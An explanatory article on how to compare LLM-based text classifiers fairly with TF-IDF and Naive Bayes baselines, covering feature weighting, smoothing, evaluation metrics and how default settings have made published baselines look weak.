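# Comparing large language model classifiers with TF-IDF and word-count baselines: what a fair comparison requires

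## What is being compared and how it is scored

Text classification assigns a document to a class from a fixed list, and that class is the document's label. Mail filters separate spam from other mail, archives file articles by subject, and companies sort reviews by whether the customer was pleased. A document can be as short as a tweet or as long as a court judgment. For decades the standard classification programs worked by counting words. Neural networks pretrained on large amounts of text have competed with them since about 2018, and a large language model can now classify a document from a written instruction, without any training on the task. Published comparisons disagree on whether the newer methods are better, and by how much. A comparison can unfairly favor either the older or the newer method if researchers set up the other carelessly.

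Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe several ways to build a classifier. A person can write rules by hand, such as labelling a review positive if it contains the word "love", or prompt a language model for a label. Most often, though, a program learns from documents that people have labelled.

A careful researcher divides those labelled documents into three sets. The classifier learns from the training set. The researcher uses the validation set (or development set) to choose between settings, and leaves the test set untouched until the end, when it is used to compute the published score. *Evaluation of text classification*, a section of a 2008 textbook, warns that this separation is easy to violate. A researcher who tries many values of a setting and keeps whichever does best on the test documents has tuned the system to those documents, and its accuracy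 on new ones will usually be much lower. When labels are scarce, the researcher can use cross-validation, which means splitting the training set into, say, ten folds, training on nine and checking the result on the tenth, repeating this until each fold has been left out once, and averaging the ten scores.

### From words to numbers

A classifier that learns from word counts needs each document as a row of numbers. The simplest such representation is the bag of words, which records the words a text contains and how often, and ignores their order. Take three very short film reviews:

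- Review A: "good film good cast"
- Review B: "not good film"
- Review C: "dull film"

Together, the reviews contain five different words, so each review becomes a row of five raw counts. The next step uses the last two rows of the table.

| | cast | dull | film | good | not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Review B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Review C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
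| Reviews containing the word (df) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| log(D/df), with D = 3 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 | 0.405 | 1.099 |

Raw counts give "film" as much weight as "dull" in Review C, although every review contains "film" and the word separates nothing. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) corrects for this. The weight of a word in a document is

tf × log(D/df)

where tf is the word's count in that document, D is the number of documents, and df is the number of documents that contain the word. With natural logarithms, a word found in one review out of three gets log(3/1) = 1.099 per occurrence, a word found in two gets log(3/2) = 0.405, and a word found in all three gets log(3/3) = 0. "Good" occurs twice in Review A, so its weight there is 2 × 0.4055 = 0.811.

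| TF-IDF | cast | dull | film | good | not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | 1.099 | 0 | 0 | 0.811 | 0 |
| Review B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.405 | 1.099 |
| Review C | 0 | 1.099 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The document-frequency part comes from search engines. Robertson recounts in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency* that Karen Spärck Jones proposed it in 1972 on the intuition that a search term found in many documents discriminates poorly between them. The logarithm makes it sensible to add the weights, because if words occurred independently, adding their logs would amount to multiplying their probabilities. The base does not matter, since changing it multiplies every weight by the same constant.

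TF-IDF weights don't depend on the labels. In Review A, "cast" gets a higher weight than "good" because it is rarer, even though "good" is the better clue to whether the reviewer liked the film. Rarity is only a rough guide to how useful a word is, so the classifier still has to learn from labelled examples which words predict the label.

Longer documents have larger counts and would dominate without a correction. Length normalisation divides each row by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. This length is √(1.099² + 0.811²) = 1.365 for Review A and √(0.405² + 1.099²) = 1.171 for Review B.

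| TF-IDF after length normalisation | cast | dull | film | good | not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | 0.805 | 0 | 0 | 0.594 | 0 |
| Review B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.346 | 0.938 |
| Review C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the text of Review A appeared twice in the same document, its raw counts would double but its normalised row would not change.

Two papers that both report "TF-IDF features" may have used different numbers, because software does not always use the formula above. *Feature extraction*, a section of the manual for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, gives the library's default as log((1 + D)/(1 + df)) + 1, followed by length normalisation. With this version, "film" has a weight of 1 per occurrence before normalisation, rather than 0. Review C's final weights are 0.861 for "dull" and 0.509 for "film", compared with 1 and 0 under the plain formula.

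Neither version captures word order, so both represent Review B as containing "good" and, separately, "not". Bigrams, or word pairs, recover some of the order by adding each pair of neighbouring words as a feature, so Review B also gets "not good" and "good film". This enlarges the vocabulary, from five features to ten for the three reviews. In scikit-learn's example, "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?" have identical word counts but differ once the pair "is this" is a feature. At realistic sizes, the rows are very long and almost all zeros. A collection of 10,000 emails might use 100,000 different words, while each email contains only 100 to 1,000 of them. Software stores only the nonzero entries, which is a large part of why these methods need so little memory and computation.

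### Four ways to arrive at a label

A trained linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, each positive word in a film review adds 2.5 to the score and each negative word subtracts 5.0. With four other features and a constant included, a review with three positive and two negative words scores 0.833, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. Logistic regression, the linear support vector machine (SVM) and Naive Bayes all work this way but set the weights differently. Such a classifier learns the task only from the labelled training documents, so renaming the classes "1" and "2" would not change its performance.

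An encoder is a pretrained language model that outputs a label instead of writing text. *Natural Language Processing Models for Robust Document Categorization* (2026) explains that BERT, the best-known encoder, is pretrained by guessing words blanked out of sentences and judging whether one sentence follows another. The researcher then adds a small output layer, called the classification head, and fine-tunes the model by training the whole network further on labelled documents. The encoder therefore learns from the same labels as the linear classifier, but it also has general knowledge of the language from pretraining. It takes word order into account, but BERT by default reads only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

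To classify a document by prompting a language model, the researcher writes an instruction, lists the classes, adds the document, and has a program match the model's written answer to one of the classes. A zero-shot prompt contains no labelled examples. A few-shot prompt contains a handful, which do not change the model's weights. In both cases the prompt describes the task in plain words, and the model can use the meaning of the class names, which a linear classifier treats as arbitrary labels. The model's pretraining text may also include the test documents or even their labels, so using a zero-shot prompt does not guarantee that they were absent from its training.

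A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It has the same prompt and the same kind of pretraining as an ordinary language model, so it has no extra information about the task. Writing the steps takes more computation for each document, and the user waits and pays for every intermediate word.

In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) ran all of these on AG News, a collection of news items divided into four topics. Their linear classifier was Complement Naive Bayes on TF-IDF features with bigrams, and their encoder was DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT.

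| Method | Labelled documents from the task | Accuracy | Time per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement Naive Bayes | 10,000 | 89.1% | 0.03 ms |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 10,000 | 90.6% | 5.4 ms |
| Qwen3.6-27B, zero-shot | none | 89.0% | 13.6 s |
| Qwen3.6-27B, few-shot | a handful (k = 5) | 88.4% | 10.3 s |
| Qwen3.5 397B, reasoning-tuned, zero-shot | none | 84.8% | 17.1 s |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned as a classifier | 10,000 | 93.3% | 42 ms |

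A fairly small language model given the 10,000 labels scored best. Comparing Naive Bayes with a zero-shot prompt therefore changes both the kind of model and the supply of labels, and the score alone does not show how much each contributes.

### Reading the scores

Scoring starts from a confusion matrix, a table that compares the classifier's labels with the true ones. Jurafsky and Martin give an invented example for 367 emails.

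| Classifier's label | Truly urgent | Truly normal | Truly spam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 8 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| Normal | 5 | 60 | 50 | 115 |
| Spam | 3 | 30 | 200 | 233 |
| Total | 16 | 100 | 251 | 367 |

Accuracy is the share of all documents that the classifier labels correctly: (8 + 60 + 200)/367 = 0.730.

The other measures are calculated for one class at a time. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the class. The classifier labeled 19 emails urgent, 8 of them correctly, so its precision on urgent mail is 8/19 = 0.421. Recall is the share of the class's members that the classifier found, here 8 of 16, or 0.500. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which for urgent mail is 0.457. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller input. A classifier with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 gets an F1 of 0.18, while an ordinary average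 would give 0.55.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 8/19 = 0.421 | 8/16 = 0.500 | 0.457 |
| Normal | 60/115 = 0.522 | 60/100 = 0.600 | 0.558 |
| Spam | 200/233 = 0.858 | 200/251 = 0.797 | 0.826 |
| Macro average | 0.600 | 0.632 | 0.614 |
| Micro average | 268/367 = 0.730 | 268/367 = 0.730 | 0.730 |

Macro averaging takes the plain mean of the per-class scores, so the 16 urgent emails count as much as the 251 spam messages. Micro averaging pools all the decisions before computing the score, so common classes count more. When every document has exactly one label, micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy. Each of the 99 mistakes is both a false positive for the predicted class and a false negative for the correct class, so the totals of the two kinds of error are equal.

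The choice between micro-F1 and macro-F1 matters most when classes differ in size. A program that labeled every one of these emails spam would have an accuracy, and so a micro-F1, of 251/367 = 0.684, less than five points below the real classifier's. Its macro-F1 would be 0.271, because it would score zero on two of the three classes. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) built a classifier for harmful Polish text, where one document can carry several labels, and tested it on a set in which 97% of the items involve crime. Labeling every item as crime, and nothing else, scores 0.910 micro-F1 on that set, so they tell readers to look at the macro-F1 column.

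### The uses of a baseline

A baseline is a simpler method run on the same task to show how much a newer method adds. The crudest baseline is a program that labels everything spam, and a classifier that can't beat it has learned nothing useful. A linear classifier on TF-IDF features is much harder to beat. If a model that needs a graphics processor can't beat it, the extra expense hasn't improved accuracy.

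The baseline can also expose a mistake in running the stronger method. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Classifier*, fine-tuned BERT on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and got a micro-F1 of 61.9 on a scale of 100. A linear SVM got 64.0. Without that comparison, 61.9 could easily have been taken for the best BERT could do, but an earlier team had reached 71.2 with BERT on the same cases. The difference came from BERT's 512-token limit. The cases average more than 1,600 words, and the earlier team had split each one into segments and combined the results, while the run that scored 61.9 lost most of the text.

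A third use is to measure how much of a task can be solved from vocabulary alone, which is why Górski and colleagues ran a bag-of-words classifier on the Polish safety task. The gap between such a classifier and an encoder trained on the same labels roughly shows what the encoder gains from context and pretraining. In the AG News table the gap is 1.5 points, though better tuning of either method would change it. The gap also varies by task, and Sada and colleagues found 5.3 points between the same two methods on Amazon product reviews. They concede that their own benchmarks favour bag-of-words methods and that the gap may be wider on tasks that depend on meaning across long stretches of text.

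### Choices to settle before comparing two scores

"TF-IDF with an SVM" leaves most of a baseline unspecified. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026), a comparison on bug reports from the Eclipse software project, describes its features in full. It uses up to 20,000 single words, word pairs and word triples, and damps the counts of repeated words. It removes common English words and any term found in fewer than five reports or more than 75% of them. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) also uses TF-IDF features, but builds them from sequences of characters.

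Tuning differs between the same two papers. The energy comparison trains its logistic regression with the library's default settings. The bug-report study uses ten-fold cross-validation to search for good settings and selects a smoothing constant (the imaginary count added to every word) of 10 for Naive Bayes, but it fixes the constant at 0.1 for the Naive Bayes in its ensemble. Unequal tuning can by itself put one model ahead of another. Górski and colleagues' model at first beat a rival on macro-F1, but the lead disappeared once they tuned both systems' decision thresholds on the same data.

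Methods described as trained on the same labels may have been trained on different numbers of them. Lin and colleagues point out that users of linear methods normally add the validation set back to the training set before the final fit, while users of BERT hold it out to decide when to stop training. When they retrained BERT on both sets for a collection of European Union laws, its micro-F1 rose from 70.8 to 75.6. Their best linear method scored 74.7, so BERT outperformed it only after being retrained on both sets.

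The models also need to be tested on the same documents. In the AG News table above, Naive Bayes and the fine-tuned models had 2,000 test items, but the prompted models had only 500 because each answer took so long. A score of 89% on 500 documents has a sampling margin of nearly three points either way. Sada and colleagues also tried a cascade that passes Naive Bayes's least confident cases to the language model, which requires both models' answers on the same documents. In that test, the language model scored 88.8% and Naive Bayes scored 85.6%, down from 89.1%, which turned a tie into a gap of about three points. Sada and colleagues do not explain the drop, but the most likely cause is that they used a different subset of the test set.

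Scores also have to use the same metric over the same classes. *Evaluation of text classification* compares two groups of published results on one news collection and finds them hard to reconcile, partly because one group averages over 90 classes and the other over 118.

Resource use is the hardest thing to compare fairly. Sada and colleagues found that Naive Bayes on a CPU had 40 to 486 times the throughput of a small language model on a GPU, depending heavily on the machine. They put energy use per document at 1.70 joules for the small language model and about 0.02 joules for Naive Bayes, but they estimated the second figure from the CPU's rated power. These figures exclude the human work of labelling 10,000 documents, which Naive Bayes needed and the zero-shot prompt did not.

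## 1998 to 2004: how raw counts and default smoothing made Naive Bayes look weak

Naive Bayes needs the least compute of the common baselines and has a reputation as the weakest. Rennie, Shih and colleagues noted in *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* (2003) that it had come last or nearly last in many published comparisons. Researchers usually gave it raw word counts and set its smoothing constant to 1 without trying other values. On one standard collection, changing either choice raised its accuracy by more than 25 points.

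### A linear classifier made by counting

By Bayes' rule, the probability that document d belongs to class c is proportional to P(c) × P(d | c): how common the class is, times how likely that class is to produce such a document. The "naive" assumption is that, within a class, each word appears independently of the others. Multinomial Naive Bayes (MNB) treats a document as a series of independent draws from the class's vocabulary, so a word that occurs three times contributes its probability three times. Logarithms turn the product of probabilities into a sum:

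score(c) = log P(c) + Σ f(i) × log θ(c, i)

Here f(i) is the count of word i in the document and θ(c, i) is the probability of word i in class c. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. Since every linear classifier computes a weighted sum like this one, Rennie and colleagues blame the poor results of Naive Bayes on how it sets the weights.

It sets them by counting:

θ(c, i) = (N(c, i) + α) / (N(c) + αn)

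N(c, i) is the number of times word i occurs in the training documents of class c, N(c) is the total number of words in those documents, n is the size of the vocabulary, and α is the smoothing constant.

Suppose Review A from the earlier example ("good film good cast") is positive, and Reviews B ("not good film") and C ("dull film") are negative. "Cast" never occurs in a negative review, so without smoothing its probability in the negative class would be zero, and the program could never label a review containing the word negative. With α = 1, the probability of "good" is (2 + 1)/(4 + 5) = 0.333 in the positive class and (1 + 1)/(5 + 5) = 0.200 in the negative class. Each "good" therefore adds log(0.333/0.200) = 0.51 to the log-odds of a positive label. The table gives this weight for every word at three values of α.

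| α | cast | good | film | dull | not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.84 | 0.91 | −0.47 | −4.39 | −4.39 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.51 | −0.30 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

A single occurrence of a rare word can determine the label when α is small, and words have almost no effect when α is large. One training review is positive and two are negative, so the class term is log(1/2) = −0.69. A new review, "good cast", scores −0.69 + 0.51 + 0.80 = 0.62 at α = 1, and the program labels it positive. At α = 10 the score falls to −0.47, so the label becomes negative, because the words no longer outweigh the class term.

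### Presence or counts

In the 1990s, "Naive Bayes" referred to two different classifiers. The Bernoulli version records only whether each vocabulary word is present. It estimates p(c, i), the share of documents in class c that contain word i, with the smoothed ratio (class documents containing the word + 1)/(class documents + 2). To score a document for class c, it multiplies together p(c, i) for every vocabulary word that is present and 1 − p(c, i) for every one that is absent.

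The two versions can disagree even on a four-word review. For "good good good dull", MNB with α = 1 adds 0.51 for each "good", and the total of 0.25 favours a positive label. The Bernoulli version counts "good" once and adds a term for each vocabulary word missing from the review. Its total is −1.05, so it labels the review negative.

In 1998, McCallum and Nigam compared the two versions on five collections in *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Text Classification*. They ranked words by mutual information, a measure of how much a word reveals about the class, and varied how many of the top words the classifiers could use. They set the smoothing constant to 1 in every experiment. The table shows each version's best accuracy on four of the collections and the vocabulary size that produced it.

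| Collection | Classes | Multinomial | Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Science web pages | 95 | 54% (1,000 words) | 41% (200 words) |
| Industry Sector company web pages | 71 | 74% (20,000 words) | 46% (1,000 words) |
| Newsgroups messages | 20 | 85% (all 42,191 words) | 74% (all words) |
| WebKB university web pages | 4 | 86% (5,000 words) | 87% (100 words) |

The fifth collection was Reuters newswire, with a separate yes-or-no task for each of the ten largest topics. The Bernoulli version's best results were 4.8 points lower than MNB's on average, and its results fell quickly as the vocabulary grew. Across the collections, MNB made 27% fewer errors on average, ranging from half as many on Industry Sector to slightly more on WebKB. These results are the best points on curves measured on the held-out documents, so they somewhat overstate the performance of both versions.

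Word counts carry information that presence alone does not. Every Reuters article contains a number because it is dated, so the presence of a number doesn't help classify it, but a high count of numbers suggests an article about company earnings. The Bernoulli version also handles long documents poorly, because they are more likely to contain any given word whatever their class. Stanford NLP's *The Bernoulli model*, a textbook section, gives an extreme example in which the classifier assigns a whole book to the class "China" because the word occurs in it once. McCallum and Nigam expected document length to explain part of their results but left testing this to later work.

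On spam, Schneider found the multinomial version only slightly more accurate. The scikit-learn manual's *Naive Bayes* page suggests that the Bernoulli version may do better on short documents and advises trying both. But a 28-point gap like the one on Industry Sector is reason enough to ask which version a paper used.

### Three faults and their repairs

Rennie and colleagues took MNB with α = 1, which they describe as common practice, and looked for reasons why its weights were poor.

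They began by illustrating the effect of unequal class sizes with two coins. Coin 1 lands heads 25% of the time and Coin 2 lands heads 20% of the time. A program is given one toss of Coin 1 and two of Coin 2, estimates each coin's rate of heads, and attributes a new head to the coin with the higher estimate. It picks Coin 2 with probability 0.27 and Coin 1 with probability 0.24, and otherwise the estimates tie. Coin 2 is picked more often despite its lower true rate because two tosses give it more chances to land heads.

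Word weights have a similar bias. The logarithm is concave, so the average of log θ over many possible training sets is lower than the log of the average θ. The gap is larger for classes with less training text, so their weights are too low.

Their remedy is Complement Naive Bayes (CNB), which estimates word probabilities for class c from every document outside c:

θ(not c, i) = (N(not c, i) + α) / (N(not c) + αn)

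The program then picks the class with the largest value of

log P(c) − Σ f(i) × log θ(not c, i)

The minus sign means that a document goes to the class whose complement it resembles least. Rennie and colleagues used a version of the Industry Sector collection that has 105 classes of 27 to 102 documents each. The largest class is almost four times the size of the smallest, but the complements differ in size by only about 1%.

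With two classes, the complement of one is the other, so CNB makes the same decisions as MNB with equal class priors. Switching to CNB therefore cannot improve the word weights in a task such as separating spam from other mail.

The next fault comes from words that travel together. Suppose that "Boston" is as common in documents about Boston as "San Francisco" is in documents about San Francisco, and that "San" and "Francisco" rarely appear apart. MNB counts "San Francisco" as two independent pieces of evidence. A document that mentions Boston five times and San Francisco three times therefore gets the label "San Francisco", since six pieces of evidence beat five. Rennie and colleagues respond by dividing each class's weights by their total size:

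w(c, i) = log θ(c, i) / Σ |log θ(c, k)|

where the sum runs over every word k in the vocabulary. They call CNB with this step weight-normalised.

Double counting can also make the class term far too small to matter. In one test on Reuters articles about barley, counting the training documents gave a difference of −5.43 between the class terms for "barley" and "not barley", but the threshold that produced the fewest errors was −94.6. Rennie and colleagues think dependent words probably caused a strong preference for "barley". Inflated evidence of this kind is one reason to heed the scikit-learn manual's warning not to take Naive Bayes probabilities too seriously.

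The third fault is that real words come in bursts. Once an article has mentioned a word, it is likely to use it again, while a multinomial model treats each use as a fresh draw. For a typical word in their data, the best-fitting multinomial gave nine occurrences in one document a probability of 10^−21.28. The observed rate was 10^−4.34, or about one document in 22,000. To damp these repeats, they replace the count with

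f′(i) = log(1 + f(i))

With base-2 logarithms, a word that occurs once keeps a value of 1, one that occurs three times gets 2, and one that occurs seven times gets 3.

They add two steps from search engines: the log(D/df) factor of TF-IDF and length normalisation. The log(D/df) factor gives less weight to common words, because small chance differences between classes in their use can add up. Length normalisation is needed because words repeat in longer documents more than length alone would suggest. A word was more likely to occur five times in a document of 80 to 160 words than twice in a document of up to 80 words. *Raising the Baseline for High-Precision Text Classifiers*, a paper on spam filtering, later derived a form of length normalisation from theory by treating Naive Bayes as pooling the opinions of many experts.

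The results below are accuracies, except for Reuters, where they are break-even points: the value at which precision and recall are equal.

| | MNB | Weight-normalised CNB | The same, with all three feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry Sector | 0.582 | 0.889 | 0.923 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.848 | 0.857 | 0.861 |
| Reuters, micro average | 0.739 | 0.782 | 0.844 |
| Reuters, macro average | 0.270 | 0.548 | 0.647 |

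The gains were large where class sizes varied and small on 20 Newsgroups, where every class has about 1,000 messages. This is consistent with unequal class sizes having hurt Naive Bayes. With all the changes, Naive Bayes came within about a percentage point of a linear SVM on Industry Sector.

A remark about smoothing in the paper also weakens its headline comparison. The table gives MNB 58.2% on Industry Sector, but Zhang and Oles had reported 84.8% in 2001. Rennie and colleagues attribute the difference to the smoothing constant, which Zhang and Oles had tuned. When Rennie and colleagues tuned it by cross-validation, their plain MNB reached similar results, but they left those runs out of the table.

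So tuning α alone recovers roughly 27 of the 31 points that separate MNB from the weight-normalised version. Tuning also improved the weight-normalised version, but the paper does not report by how much, so the gap between the two when both are tuned is unknown. A reader who saw only the table would credit the complement method with an improvement that could mostly have come from a better α.

### Changing the features and keeping the classifier

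Kibriya, Frank and colleagues (2004), in *Multinomial Naive Bayes for Text Categorization Revisited*, asked how much of the improvement came from the features. They kept plain MNB with α = 1 and changed only its input. Their TF-IDF formula includes the damping of repeated words:

log(f + 1) × log(D/df)

They tried it without length normalisation, with every document's vector scaled to the average length in the collection, and with every vector scaled to length 1.

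| | Raw counts | TF-IDF | TF-IDF, average length | TF-IDF, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, all words | 88.4 | 91.4 | 92.6 | 89.7 |
| WebKB, all words | 80.1 | 79.9 | 80.2 | 75.1 |
| WebKB, 10,000 words | 81.3 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 79.9 |
| Industry Sector, all words | 54.2 | 85.7 | 88.4 | 84.1 |
| Reuters, macro average | 34.4 | 45.2 | 42.1 | 20.1 |
| Reuters, micro average | 78.5 | 78.8 | 76.5 | 70.9 |

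On Industry Sector, TF-IDF alone added 31 points, and scaling to average length added almost three more. The total gain on 20 Newsgroups was about four points. WebKB with its full vocabulary showed almost no gain, so TF-IDF does not reliably improve results on every collection.

Removing the HTML tags from Industry Sector, a collection of web pages, raised MNB on raw counts from 54.2% to 64.0% but lowered it on average-length TF-IDF from 88.4% to 81.4%. Kibriya and colleagues do not discuss this reversal. One possible reason is that tags swamp raw counts because every page repeats them, while TF-IDF already discounts the common tags and can use any clues in the rarer ones. A researcher who chooses preprocessing steps by testing them on raw counts and then switches to TF-IDF may therefore keep a step that now hurts performance.

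Kibriya and colleagues found that with average-length TF-IDF, plain MNB beat CNB on every version of 20 Newsgroups and WebKB they tried. CNB stayed ahead on Industry Sector, at 92.4% against 88.4% with the full vocabulary. Unequal class sizes alone do not explain this, because WebKB's classes are unequal too, and Kibriya and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from the evidence when CNB helps. They also found that weight normalisation, the remedy for the Boston problem, made a negligible difference, with CNB mostly scoring slightly higher without it.

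CNB also won by a wide margin on Reuters, with a macro average of 69.6, but there the comparison had changed two things at once. A Reuters article can have several topics, so the researcher needs a score for each topic that is comparable across articles. For MNB, Kibriya and colleagues compared a model of the topic's own articles with a model of all the others. CNB's scores do not work that way, so for CNB they followed Rennie and compared a model of the whole training set with a model of everything outside the topic:

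score = Σ f(i) × (w(all, i) − w(rest, i))

With this scoring method, MNB's results became identical to CNB's. The method avoids estimating a model from a handful of articles, which was also the motivation for CNB, but a researcher can use it and still call the classifier MNB. Rennie and colleagues also scored the two classifiers differently, which probably explains much of the advantage they reported for CNB on rare topics.

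### When smoothing outweighs the documents

Unit-length scaling, the standard form of length normalisation, gave MNB a macro average of only 20.1 on Reuters, compared with 34.4 for raw counts. Kibriya and colleagues suggest that the scaled values become so small that the smoothing constant dominates the estimates. They say a much smaller constant might help, but they did not test this.

The arithmetic makes their explanation plausible. Suppose a class has 100 training documents, each containing 50 different words once, and the vocabulary is 10,000 words. With raw counts, the documents contribute 100 × 50 = 5,000 to the class total, and smoothing with α = 1 contributes 10,000, or 67% of the total. Scaling each document to unit length turns each 1 into 1/√50 = 0.141, so a document contributes 7.07 instead of 50. The 100 documents then contribute 707, and smoothing makes up 93% of the total.

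For example, if a useful word occurs in 30 of the 100 documents in this class and 3 of the 100 in another, its weight without smoothing would be log(30/3) = 2.30.

| | From the documents | From smoothing | Smoothing's share | Weight of the useful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts, α = 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67% | 2.05 |
| Unit length, α = 1 | 707 | 10,000 | 93% | 1.30 |
| Unit length, α = 0.01 | 707 | 100 | 12% | 2.28 |

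In this example, unit-length features with α = 1 give the same word probabilities as raw counts with α = 7.07. A researcher who normalises the documents but leaves α at 1 therefore makes the smoothing about seven times as strong, probably without meaning to.

The effect is largest for small classes. If a class has only 10 documents, smoothing supplies 95% of the total with raw counts and 99% with unit-length vectors. With unit-length vectors, a word that occurs in all 10 documents is only 2.4 times as probable as a word that occurs in none, compared with 11 times for raw counts. This matches the Reuters results, where unit length lowered the macro average, which gives rare topics equal weight, by 14 points and the micro average by under 8.

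The effect of smoothing also helps to reconcile the two papers. Rennie and colleagues found unit-length scaling to be the most useful of their three feature changes, but they applied it to CNB, which pools the documents of all the other classes. Industry Sector has about 46 training documents per class and about 4,800 in all. If each document had 50 different words from a vocabulary of 10,000, smoothing at α = 1 would make up 97% of the total word weight for an average class but only 23% for its complement. Smoothing therefore distorts CNB much less than MNB when vectors have unit length. This may be why Kibriya and colleagues got 92.4% from CNB and 84.1% from MNB on the same unit-length features.

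The benefit of tuning α on raw counts is also consistent with this. Tuning α raised the Industry Sector score on word counts to 84.8%, close to the 85.7% that TF-IDF reached with α = 1. Rennie and colleagues do not report which value of α they selected. Neither paper tests MNB with both good features and a tuned α, so neither shows the best that the plain classifier could do.

### The same case in current software

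People usually build this baseline today by joining two scikit-learn components with their default settings, which recreate the unit-length case.

The scikit-learn documentation gives unit length as the default normalisation for *TfidfVectorizer* and α = 1.0 as the default smoothing for *sklearn.naive_bayes.MultinomialNB*. The smoothing default has lasted. ASReview, a tool for screening research papers, builds its classifier on a more recent version of MultinomialNB and lists the same value. The release notes for scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) list only one changed model, and it is unrelated to Naive Bayes.

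Scikit-learn's default settings differ from the 2004 experiment in two ways. They do not damp repeated words, and their document-frequency formula never falls below 1, so common words keep more weight. Neither difference removes the smoothing problem. Whatever the weighting, the values in a unit-length vector with 50 nonzero entries cannot add up to more than √50, or about 7.07, and the unequal values that TF-IDF produces add up to less. In the example above, smoothing would therefore make up at least 93% of the total under the default settings.

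Unit length has a second effect when a new document is classified, because the document's values shrink while the class term stays the same size. Suppose 1% of training documents belong to a class, so the class term is log(0.01/0.99) = −4.6. A new document has 50 different words, of which ten each have a weight of 1 in favour of the class and the rest are neutral. With raw counts the evidence adds up to 10 and the document gets the rare label, but with equal values in a unit-length vector it adds up to only 1.4, which is too little to outweigh the class term. The class term's greater influence can lower recall and F1 on rare classes. It does not affect break-even points, because these depend only on how the scores rank the documents, and the class term adds the same amount to every document's score for a topic.

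Users would learn little of this from the documentation. According to the page for MNB, fractional values such as TF-IDF "may also work", and according to the manual, they are known to work well in practice. Both statements are fair but incomplete. Unit-length TF-IDF beat raw counts on 20 Newsgroups and, by 30 points, on Industry Sector, but a researcher who sees such an improvement has no reason to suspect that a different α might add more.

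The documentation page for scikit-learn's *ComplementNB* shows that weight normalisation is off by default, following two older software packages. Most published "Complement Naive Bayes" scores from scikit-learn therefore probably come from a simpler method than the weight-normalised one in the 2003 table. Omitting this step is unlikely to lower scores much, since it made little difference in the 2004 tests. The class also defaults to α = 1.

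Tuning α takes little computation, because training Naive Bayes is little more than counting words, but the range of values needs some thought. Lale, a library that tunes scikit-learn models automatically, searches from 10^−10 to 1, so it never tries a value above the usual default of 1. The bug-report study described earlier selected 10, which is outside that range. A search from perhaps 0.0001 to 100 in multiples of ten would cover values above and below the default, and takes seven runs per set of features.

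### One collection, scores from 46% to 92%

The published results for Industry Sector show how much the words "Naive Bayes" can cover.

| Source | Version | Features | α | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCallum and Nigam | Bernoulli | presence, 1,000 words | 1 | 46% |
| Kibriya and colleagues | MNB | counts, all words | 1 | 54.2% |
| Rennie and colleagues | MNB | counts | 1 | 58.2% |
| Kibriya and colleagues | MNB | counts, HTML tags removed | 1 | 64.0% |
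| McCallum and Nigam | MNB | counts, 20,000 words | 1 | 74% |
| Kibriya and colleagues | MNB | TF-IDF, unit length | 1 | 84.1% |
| Zhang and Oles | MNB | word features | tuned | 84.8% |
| Kibriya and colleagues | MNB | TF-IDF, average length | 1 | 88.4% |
| Rennie and colleagues | CNB, weight-normalised | counts | 1 | 88.9% |
| Kibriya and colleagues | CNB | TF-IDF, unit length | 1 | 92.4% |

Some of the spread comes from differences in the data. McCallum and Nigam used an edition with 71 classes and trained on a larger share of the documents, which makes their task easier than the 105-class one. But Kibriya and colleagues used the same pages and the same α for all four of their MNB results, and accuracy still ranged from 54.2% to 88.4%.

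A reader can therefore learn little about Naive Bayes from a reported score of 58% without knowing the version, the vocabulary, the weighting and scaling of the features, and the value of α and how the researcher chose it. For documents with several labels, the reader also needs to know the scoring method. If a new method beats an MNB baseline by 20 points on a task with many small classes, and the paper gives no value for α, the baseline's settings could account for the whole margin.

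## From break-even points to F1: how precision, recall and F1 are read together

The Reuters results in the last section are break-even points, a common measure of text classifier performance in the 1990s. Most classifiers compute a score for each document and assign the label when the score passes a decision threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. According to *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, a survey of the period's work, researchers varied the threshold, plotted precision against recall and reported the value at which the two were equal. If precision and recall were never exactly equal, researchers averaged the closest pair of values.

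Joachims's *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines* (1998) used the break-even point to argue for SVMs. Across 90 Reuters topics, the micro-averaged break-even point was 86.4 for an SVM, 82.3 for k-nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training documents) and 72.0 for Naive Bayes. Joachims chose the older methods' settings by their scores on the test set, which favoured those methods, while the SVM's settings came from a theoretical estimate that did not use the test set. But the only Naive Bayes setting Joachims reports varying is vocabulary size, so poor smoothing may have lowered this baseline's score too.

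Precision and recall are equal at the break-even point. Both have the number of true positives as their numerator, so this happens when there are as many false positives as false negatives. The classifier then flags exactly as many documents as belong to the class. Researchers can find the threshold that produces this result only by consulting the test labels, which are not available when a classifier is in use.

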